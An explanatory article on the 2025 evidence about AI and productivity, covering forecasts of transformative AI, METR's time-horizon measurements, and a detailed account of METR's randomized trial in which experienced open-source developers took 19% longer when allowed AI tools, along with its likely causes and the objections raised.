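# The 2025 evidence on AI and productivity, and what it meant for forecasts of transformative AI

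## What was expected of AI in early 2025, and how productivity is measured

Research on AI and productivity measures how much more work people, firms and economies get done when they use AI. Interest grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. About two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company had more than 300 million weekly users.

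Economists want such measurements because productivity largely determines how fast living standards can rise. People also used them to argue about how soon transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters and company leaders expected it within a few years. If they were right, one might expect AI to be making skilled people noticeably faster already. In the summer of 2025, three findings pointed the other way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. A report from MIT's Project NANDA said that 95% of organizations got no return from generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images), and US Census data showed AI use slipping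 at large firms.

### Forecasts at the start of 2025

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought the first AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure, so the forecast was about the share of code AI would write, not the share of a programmer's job it would do. He also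 forecast, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields and able to do any work a person can do remotely.

In a submission to the White House the same month, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", its term for systems of about this description, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company was firmer in its public summary, where it said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

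In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April, the forecasters Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how this might happen. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress (the discovery of better methods for building and training models) by 50%. By January 2027 a newer model triples the pace. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed.

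That huge workforce speeds up algorithmic progress by only a factor of four, because adding more coding labor brings diminishing returns and the AI still lacks "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Historically, about half of all AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so AI 2027 translates the factor of four into roughly a doubling of overall progress. The largest multipliers come later in the scenario, when AI takes over the research as well as the coding. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a multiplier of 250 to an AI vastly better at AI research than the best human.

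So the scenario depends on AI R&D acceleration, the degree to which AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI. The companion *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is also sensitive to this speedup. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in their code that had overstated the speedup from AIs short of a superhuman coder, and this alone had shifted their model's median date by about nine months.

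In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that the year in the title was Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median, the date with even odds of coming earlier or later, had already moved to 2028, and other team members had later medians still, so 2027 was never the team's consensus. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". For the superhuman coder, Lifland gave a median of 2030, with a range that ran past 2050, and Jurkovic gave a median of 2028. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

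### METR and the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic built one of their two models on a trend that METR had published weeks before. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Its research covers the automation of AI R&D, and its *Progress Report* (2025) lists among METR's aims a better understanding of how benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) relate to what AI can do in the real world.

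In early 2025, models beat experts on most exam-style questions, yet METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that they could not reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant. To address this puzzle, METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. At the short end, a person needs three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules left to be inferred from examples, takes about an hour, and the hardest tasks take a working day or more. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model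 about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The model should therefore complete a task with $t = h$ half the time, and $h$ is its time horizon.

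In March 2025 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Requiring an 80% success rate reduced it to 15 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 207 days. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at that level of confidence, was 166 to 240 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR noted that a tenfold error in the measured horizon would move that date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is little more than three doublings.

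The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

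For productivity, the most important detail is whom METR compared the models with. It timed capable professionals, but they were as new to each task as a new hire would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour time horizon might therefore correspond to work that someone who knows the project well finishes in ten minutes.

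### From a test score to economic growth

Even a perfect measure of an AI model's capability would not show how much the model will raise economic output. The model has to make tasks faster, faster tasks have to make workers more productive, more productive workers have to make firms more profitable, and these gains have to be large and widespread enough to show in national output. A gain can shrink or vanish at any step.

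Someone using a model that succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks it attempts must still write the instructions, wait, check the result, and do the task by hand when the result is wrong. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the model saves no time. METR notes that some work, where errors are serious or hard to spot, is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

A programmer who spends ten hours of a forty-hour week writing code saves five hours, or one eighth of the week, if a tool halves that time. Meetings, design and the review of other people's code take as long as before. Similarly, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity at AI companies might yield only 15% faster algorithmic progress, because experiments must still wait for computing power.

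The five hours the programmer saves show up in the firm's accounts only if the firm sells more or pays for less labor. If the work is held up by a customer's approval or a safety check, the programmer just finishes sooner and waits longer. The firm also has to pay for the tool. And if competitors all adopt the same tool and cut their prices, customers get the benefit, so the economy can gain with little P&L impact (change in any one company's profit and loss statement).

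National output also depends on how many firms use AI and how large the affected work is. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned about 2% of GDP in 2021. If all of them could do all of their work in 56% less time, the one-time saving would be roughly 1.1% of GDP. That is a lot of money, but far less than an industrial revolution would produce. This helps explain why forecasters such as Kokotajlo focus instead on AI research, where faster work leads to better models without first having to raise anyone's profits.

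### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can look for gains at any of these links with several methods. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly assign who works with AI or which tasks allow it, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool. Observational records, such as a company's code logs, cover far more people doing their ordinary jobs, but AI use is not randomly assigned. In surveys, workers or managers report how much they use AI and what they believe they get from it. Surveys are cheap and cover many people, but they measure beliefs about AI's effects rather than the effects themselves. A case report describes what happened at one company or on one project, often in useful detail but usually without a comparison.

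A persistent concern with records and surveys is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. If programmers use AI mainly for easy jobs, the jobs done with AI will take less time even if the tool saves none. Trials can have this problem too, when people drop out or decline to take part.

### Coding studies before the METR trial

Software was the natural place to measure AI's effect on productivity, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. The best-known early result is a 56% speedup. In this literature, "speedup" normally means the percentage by which AI reduces the time a task takes, so a 56% speedup means working about 2.3 times as fast.

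Peng and colleagues got that figure from a randomized trial in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelance programmers online and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, with higher pay for faster work. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot users took an average of 71 minutes and the others took 161.

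The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial showed that Copilot helped on this task but gave only a rough estimate of how much. The averages exclude ten Copilot users and fifteen other participants who never finished, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants guessed that Copilot had produced a gain of 35%, less than the trial measured. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

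Becker and colleagues also cite a 21% speedup that Paradis and colleagues found on a different set task. They object that the tasks in such studies are artificial. Writing a basic web server is unlike most professional programming, and it closely resembles examples that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The programmers could also see in advance the automatic tests their code had to pass.

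Other researchers studied programmers at their normal work. Some ran randomized trials, and others used natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who gets the AI tool. They found that programmers with the tool produced 14% to 51% more output, measured in lines of code, commits (saved batches of changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for others to review and merge).

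Counts of lines of code and pull requests can rise without any more useful work getting done, because AI can change how much work each line or pull request represents. AI may write forty lines where a person would have written fifteen that do the same thing. A programmer may submit a new feature as three small pull requests instead of one large one, which triples the count without changing the software. Deleting five hundred redundant lines may be useful work, but it lowers the line count. Becker and colleagues dealt with this problem by having programmers list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly deciding which tasks allowed AI and measuring how long each one took.

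## The METR trial of experienced developers

METR's time-horizon tests could not show whether AI saved people time at work. METR told participants, in instructions that Becker and colleagues reproduce, that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and so create a feedback loop. It also expected speedup to remain a useful measure for longer than benchmark scores, which soon reach their ceiling. Even a weak model can save a person a little time, and a very strong one may still be unable to replace that person.

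### The developers and their projects

The researchers recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, use and propose changes to. They advertised through professional networks and on Reddit, and contacted active contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the website that hosts much of this code. Fifty-one people filled in a survey, and the researchers chose about 20 who had contributed a lot to their projects and could take part. Several dropped out early, and the researchers discarded the work of three participants, two because their projects paused development and one because of widespread cheating, leaving a final group of 16.

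Most of the 16 developers had been software engineers for over a decade. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, more than half the time it had existed, and had made 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The projects had strict standards, and another developer normally reviewed each change before it was merged.

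These developers were experts on the code they were changing, unlike the people METR had timed for its time horizons. That set a much higher bar for the AI. They were less expert with AI tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that became the main tool in the trial.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, because developers might then have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner. Hourly pay gave them no financial reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI.

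### Real tasks and a coin flip

Each developer began by listing work that the project needed anyway, such as bugs to fix and features to add. The researchers asked for tasks of two hours or less, so developers broke up larger ones. Developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and for many tasks they also rated how familiar they were with that kind of work.

After a developer had defined a task and made forecasts for it, the researchers flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. Developers therefore could not choose an easier task after learning that AI was not allowed. Their forecasts also could not depend on the coin flip, which became important in the analysis. The researchers had assigned 25 early tasks by a slightly different random method, but leaving these out barely changes the result.

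On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none if they thought it would not help. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including editors that use a language model to complete lines of code, but they could still use search engines.

One task came from stdlib, a collection of JavaScript functions. A function that splits text into sentences mishandled phrases such as "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" because it counted every exclamation mark as a sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

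Developers could do their tasks in any order and sometimes worked on several at once. They usually recorded their screens. After finishing a task they submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and logged the time they had spent before and after the review. They counted only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer.

METR gave the developers Cursor Pro subscriptions and a short training session. The developers had to show they could ask Cursor's agent for a change to their own code, accept the change and undo it. In a sample of recordings, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. They completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025.

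The researchers also used the recordings to check whether developers had followed the rules. Developers had used AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed, at least once apparently by accident. In about 16% of 44 recordings of tasks where the coin allowed AI, developers never prompted a model. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which is not quite the same as the effect of using it. A company that gives its programmers an AI tool is in a similar situation, since some of them won't use it on some jobs.

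The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, and the imbalance does not by itself favor either condition. The tasks averaged two hours each, for a total of nearly 500 hours of work. Individual developers completed between 2 and 28 tasks.

### Estimating the effect

The researchers wanted to know by what percentage allowing AI changes the time a task takes:

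$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI barred}} - 1$$

"Expected" here means the average over tasks of this kind. A negative $S$ is a speedup, so $S$ is −50% if tasks take half as long with AI and +100% if they take twice as long. A developer who takes 19% longer gets about 16% less done per hour, because 1 divided by 1.19 is about 0.84.

The simplest way to estimate $S$ is to compare the average logged times in each group. By this method, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder, which makes AI look worse than it should. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but with groups of 136 and 110 tasks, a difference of this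 size can easily arise by chance.

Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that here compares tasks with and without AI while allowing for differences in their forecast length:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

For task $i$, $T_i$ is the time it took and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI, as decided by a coin flip, and 0 if not. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\delta$ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects how long the task took.

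Suppose two tasks have the same forecast, and developers may use AI on only one of them, chosen by coin flip. The terms with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are the same for both, so the expected difference between their log times is $\beta$. Since a difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, AI multiplies the time by $e^{\beta}$, and $S = e^{\beta} - 1$. The researchers estimated $\beta$ at about 0.17, which makes $S$ 19%.

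*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) describes the calculation without logarithms. Divide the actual time for each task by the forecast time, and the result is 19% higher when AI is allowed. This slightly simplifies the method, but it shows why the developers did not need to be good forecasters. Programmers often underestimate how long a job will take, but these developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI, so any such error affected both groups of tasks alike.

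Adjusting for the forecasts also makes the estimate more precise, because they explain part of the variation in how long tasks take. Some tasks take minutes and others take hours, and these differences can easily hide an effect of about 20%.

The difference in forecasts probably explains only part of the drop from 34% to 19%. The AI group's tasks had forecasts about 9% longer, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 still leaves a slowdown of about 23%. Using logarithms may explain much of the rest, because it gives less weight to the few very long tasks that can pull up a simple average. Becker and colleagues also tried three other regressions, which gave similar results.

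These results rely on times reported by the developers, who knew which tasks allowed AI. Someone who believed in the tools might have logged a little less time when using them. To check for such errors, the researchers used the length of the screen recordings instead. For the tasks they could compare, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own times, so misreporting does not seem to have produced the result.

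About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so the researchers estimated how long changes after review would have taken. They used the average for each group, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tested two extreme assumptions. Adding an hour to each unreviewed task done without AI, and nothing to those done with it, gave a slowdown of 14%. Adding the hour only to the unreviewed tasks done with AI gave a slowdown of 23%.

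### A slowdown of 2% to 39%

The 19% estimate has a wide margin of error. METR (2026), which reports on a later repeat of the trial, gives that estimate's 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. A task that takes an hour without AI could therefore take about 61 minutes with it, a negligible difference, or about 83 minutes, which would be a good reason to stop using the tool. The trial gives fairly good evidence that AI did not save these developers time on these tasks, but how much time they lost is uncertain.

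The interval barely excludes zero. Its width implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.08 for $\beta$, so the estimate is a little over two standard errors from zero. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero in about 3 out of 100 trials.

Becker and colleagues ranked the tasks done with AI and those done without it separately, from quickest to slowest. The tasks with AI took longer at nearly every point in the ranking, so a few disastrous tasks do not explain the slowdown. They also estimated the effect for each developer and found that three quarters were slower with AI. These individual estimates are rough because no developer completed more than 28 tasks.

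The machine learning researcher Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, doubted that the interval means much. He objected that the regression assumes AI has the same effect on everyone, and that the unexplained part of each task's time is independent across tasks. But developers chose the order of their tasks. They might be tired by the fourth task of the day, or get better with a new tool after using it eight times. One task can then affect the time for another, and a standard error that doesn't account for this may be too small.

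Because Becker and colleagues randomized which tasks allowed AI, $\beta$ still estimates an average effect even if AI helps some developers and hinders others. The objection about independence is harder to dismiss. They recalculated the interval in several ways, some of which allow for similarities among tasks by the same developer. Most gave similar results, but one method, which repeatedly draws a random sample of developers and then a random sample of their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. The published interval begins only 2% above zero, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

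Recht would have preferred to report only the average time in each group and how much the times varied. But those averages give the 34% figure, so this simpler analysis would have made AI look worse.

The interval covers only the uncertainty about these 16 developers and tasks like theirs. A trial with different people, projects or tools could have a different true effect, and one trial cannot show how much such effects vary. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates this variation by assuming that results would differ among trials of AI tools about as much as they do among trials of the same question in medicine and economics.

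On this basis, the chance that AI slows developers down on average across such trials is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. In one version of the model, the next trial could plausibly find anything from developers working 2.4 times as fast to developers taking 2.8 times as long. These ranges come mostly from the borrowed figures and would change with a different comparison. The reanalysis is a reason to be careful about generalizing from one trial, but it doesn't suggest that METR measured the wrong thing, since the estimate for METR's own developers is almost unchanged.

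### What developers and experts expected

The developers thought that AI was making them faster. Their forecasts for the 246 tasks averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. At the end of the study, after weeks of working with the tools, they answered a single question about how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. On average, they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

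While the trial was still under way, the researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. They recruited 34 economists, mainly academics and doctoral students, and 54 machine learning experts from leading AI companies and universities. They gave all of them a description of the trial, a list of the projects and an introduction to the tools. They offered about a third of the experts up to $100 and the rest up to $50, and paid less the further a prediction was from the true result.

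Economists predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by an average of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Earlier trials on set tasks had found similar savings. Individual guesses varied widely, but none of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown. The table applies each average to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Time for a 60-minute task |
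|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

So a developer whose task would take 60 minutes without AI expects it to take 46 with AI, spends about 71, and afterwards believes it took 48, which is about 23 minutes too low.

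This is a simplification, because the developers gave one estimate for the whole study and did not try to recall each task. They had also logged their times, so the developer in the example has a record of the 71 minutes. The mistake may instead be about how long the task would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 71 minutes and believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken 89 minutes by hand, when it would have taken 60. Nobody does the same task both ways, so developers can't discover this mistake by comparing the two times.

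Joel Becker, who led the trial with Nate Rush, discussed the gap with the podcast host McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. McKenzie pointed out that programmers absorbed in their work often lose track of time. Becker thought the developers' misjudgment was more remarkable than that, because they had written down their forecasts, their actual times and notes on where AI had helped, and so were unusually well placed to judge its effect.

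Although the developers misjudged whether AI would shorten their tasks, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked the actual times perfectly, and 0 that they were no guide at all. At about 0.6, developers could usually tell a long task from a short one, though any single forecast could be far off. The two correlations were similar, so allowing AI did not make the tasks' relative lengths harder to predict.

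The developers had a reasonable sense of where AI would help most, but they were too optimistic about it nearly everywhere. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they had predicted larger time savings, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time.

A month after publishing the trial, METR (2025) explained that it had considered presenting the result under the heading "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for the overestimate was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and METR thought the overestimate more likely to hold in other settings than the exact size of the slowdown. The measured effect is about two standard errors from zero, but about five from the 20% saving that developers reported. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, or AI had made no difference, developers would still have greatly overestimated how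 much time it saved them.

METR nevertheless put the slowdown in the headline. It was confident in the measurement and thought that leaving it out of the headline would play down a real finding that was in some tension with its own work on time horizons. It also worried that its researchers might be overestimating what AI could do, in which case giving the slowdown less prominence would mislead people.

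In the trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers underestimated how much Copilot had helped them, so the gap in METR's trial does not show that people always overestimate AI's help. Becker told McKenzie that he would call such self-reports unreliable, but that METR's trial was too small to show they are systematically too optimistic. This matters for tracking AI R&D acceleration because one proposed method is to ask AI researchers how much faster the tools make them, and Becker thought people should not rely much on the answers.

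## Why the developers were slower, and how far the result reaches

The developers in METR's trial were allowed, but not required, to use AI on some tasks. They could have stopped using it if it was wasting their time, so one might expect AI to make no difference at worst. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) recalled that the slowdown therefore made him suspect a problem with the experiment. He and his colleagues went through many hours of screen recordings to find out what had taken the extra time.

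### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labeled what developers were doing, to within about ten seconds, in 143 hours of recordings, which covered about 29% of the time developers spent on their tasks. They excluded recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had logged. That left 84 hours of video covering 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed.

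On those 44 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than they did without AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen. One participant later wrote that in his ordinary work he would look at social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it finished, though he had been more disciplined during the trial.

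Tasks took longer with AI, so a smaller share of time spent coding doesn't always mean less time coding. For example, coding takes about 18 minutes whether it fills 30% of a 60-minute task or 25% of a 71-minute task. After allowing for this, Newman concluded that AI saved a moderate amount of time on coding and research, but that prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than was saved. Testing and debugging took about as long with AI as without it.

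Newman also reports that the labeled recordings leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos cost less to label. The recordings therefore represent ordinary tasks done with AI better than tasks where AI slowed someone down by hours.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Some were ways AI could waste time directly, and some were possible flaws in the experiment. Others were reasons why these developers might be unusually fast without AI, or why AI might do unusually badly on their projects. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and they could not tell whether the other ten did.

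Developers probably kept using tools that slowed them down because they believed the tools were saving them time. Philipp Burckhardt, who took part as a developer of stdlib, estimated in his exit interview that AI had sped him up by 20% to 30%. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he suggested that people remember watching an agent build a working tool in seconds and forget the many small corrections that follow. He described repeatedly asking Cursor's agent to fix a rule for checking code style, when it would have been better to throw the code away and start over.

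AI also had less to contribute because the developers knew their projects well. If an expert already knows the solution and only has to type it, explaining the task to an AI is extra work. For about half of the tasks, developers rated how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. One developer, using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The ratings are better evidence than this estimate because developers gave them before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI.

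The AI probably performed worse because the projects were large and complex. One developer said it introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganization of code, and another said it began editing unrelated parts of a file. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because the researchers had few small projects for comparison. They relied on the developers' comments and on the contrast with earlier trials, in which programmers wrote small programs from scratch.

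Unreliable output took up developers' time whether or not they used it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. All the developers said they had to modify it, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and writing the code by hand.

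A simple calculation shows how this can add up to a slowdown. Suppose a change takes $h$ minutes by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting and checking the result take $c$ minutes, and the result is usable with probability $p$. If it is not usable, the developer does the work by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

$$c + (1-p)\,h$$

which is less than $h$ only if $p$ is greater than $c/h$. With $h = 20$, $c = 10$ and $p = 0.44$, the change takes about 21 minutes on average, slightly longer than without AI, and any cleaning up adds to that. The real acceptance rate includes short autocomplete suggestions, which take seconds to reject, so it cannot simply be put into the formula. Becker suggested in his talk that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking, but he had not measured such a threshold.

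The fifth likely cause is that much of what developers knew about their projects was not written down. One developer knew that a strange-looking line of code had to stay because older data depended on it, and found it very hard to give a model this kind of knowledge. Another said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Burckhardt had the same trouble, because each session with the agent started without the understanding he had built up over years.

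### Why the trial could not settle the causes

One of the ten unclear factors is that AI may have led developers to do more work than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the extra lines may have been padding. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, though they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

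Developers also chose the order of their tasks and might have saved those with AI for when they were tired, though nobody reported doing this. Slow responses from the AI may have mattered too, although one developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. First drafts written with AI may have needed more repair after review, but the difference was small. Cursor normally generated only a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) at a time. Having a model make many attempts and pick the best might have worked better, although earlier trials had found speedups without this.

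The researchers found evidence against an unfamiliar code editor as the cause of the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Unfinished tasks do not explain the result either. Developers failed to complete only 13 of the tasks they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it, and those who completed all of theirs were still 21% slower with AI. The researchers also considered four other explanations unlikely: outdated models, cheating or too little use of AI, the way they measured time, and their choice of statistical method.

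To test whether a factor mattered, Becker and colleagues added it to their regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3\,(\mathrm{AI}_i \times X_i) + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is 1 if the task has the feature, such as being familiar to the developer, and 0 if not. The effect of AI is $\beta_1$ on tasks without the feature and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ on tasks with it, so $\beta_3$ is how much the feature changes the effect.

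The trial was too small to estimate $\beta_3$ well. If a feature divides the tasks into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them is about twice that of the overall effect, or 0.16 instead of 0.08. To reach the usual threshold for significance, AI would have to have no effect in one group and cause a slowdown of about 37% in the other. Testing 21 factors at that threshold would also produce about one false positive on average, even if none of them mattered. The researchers randomized only whether developers could use AI, so familiar tasks may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways that could be the real cause. The researchers therefore called their analysis of the factors speculative.

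### Objections and replies

Many readers objected that 16 developers were too few. Burckhardt replied that the developers had completed 246 tasks, and that the trial compared each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, so differences in skill could not distort the result. He added that if AI had cut the time by 40%, as the outside experts predicted, a measured slowdown this large would have been almost impossible. The measured effect is more than eight standard errors from that prediction, though the size of the slowdown is much less certain.

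Another common objection was that the developers did not know how to use Cursor, which more than half of them had never tried. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog in July 2025 that AI coding tools are harder to learn than most people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning. Nate Rush of METR replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. Before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting, which over 90% of the developers had done before. Rush also pointed out that long use of AI might make programmers worse at working without it, in which case AI would seem to help more even if they were no faster with it than before.

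The trial found little evidence that practice with AI reduced the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI on tasks after the 50-hour mark. But after publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test.

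The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identifies the developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student. He had the largest speedup in the trial, taking 38% less time on tasks. According to The Decoder (2025), Anthony thought that developers treat AI as a "magic bullet" and spend too long with it because it often seems close to a solution. He did not think the others lacked skill. His explanation fits well with over-optimism, but one person's experience cannot show how much everyone else would gain from better habits.

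Some developers may have used AI too much because they were in an experiment. Newman reports that developers who said they had used AI as they normally would completed 70 of the tasks, those who were experimenting with it completed 119, and those who used it as much as possible completed 57. The developers who used it normally were still slower with AI, but by less. Burckhardt admitted he had been "a bit overeager", partly because he wanted to learn Cursor.

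Burckhardt also thought that recording the screen and tracking time for one task at a time made developers sit and watch the AI. He later switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and leaves it running in the background while he does something else. The trial's rules allowed developers to work on several tasks at once, but few people worked with agents this way in early 2025. The trial therefore provides little evidence about developers who give jobs to several agents and review the results later.

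Developers could also have kept some tasks out of the trial, and at least one did. The participant who had mentioned social media wrote that he did not submit important or daunting tasks because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. He also held back large, open-ended work on new features, because small, well-defined tasks seemed better suited to the study. He thought AI might have helped more with the work he left out. Random assignment cannot correct for these omissions, since it applies only to the tasks developers submit.

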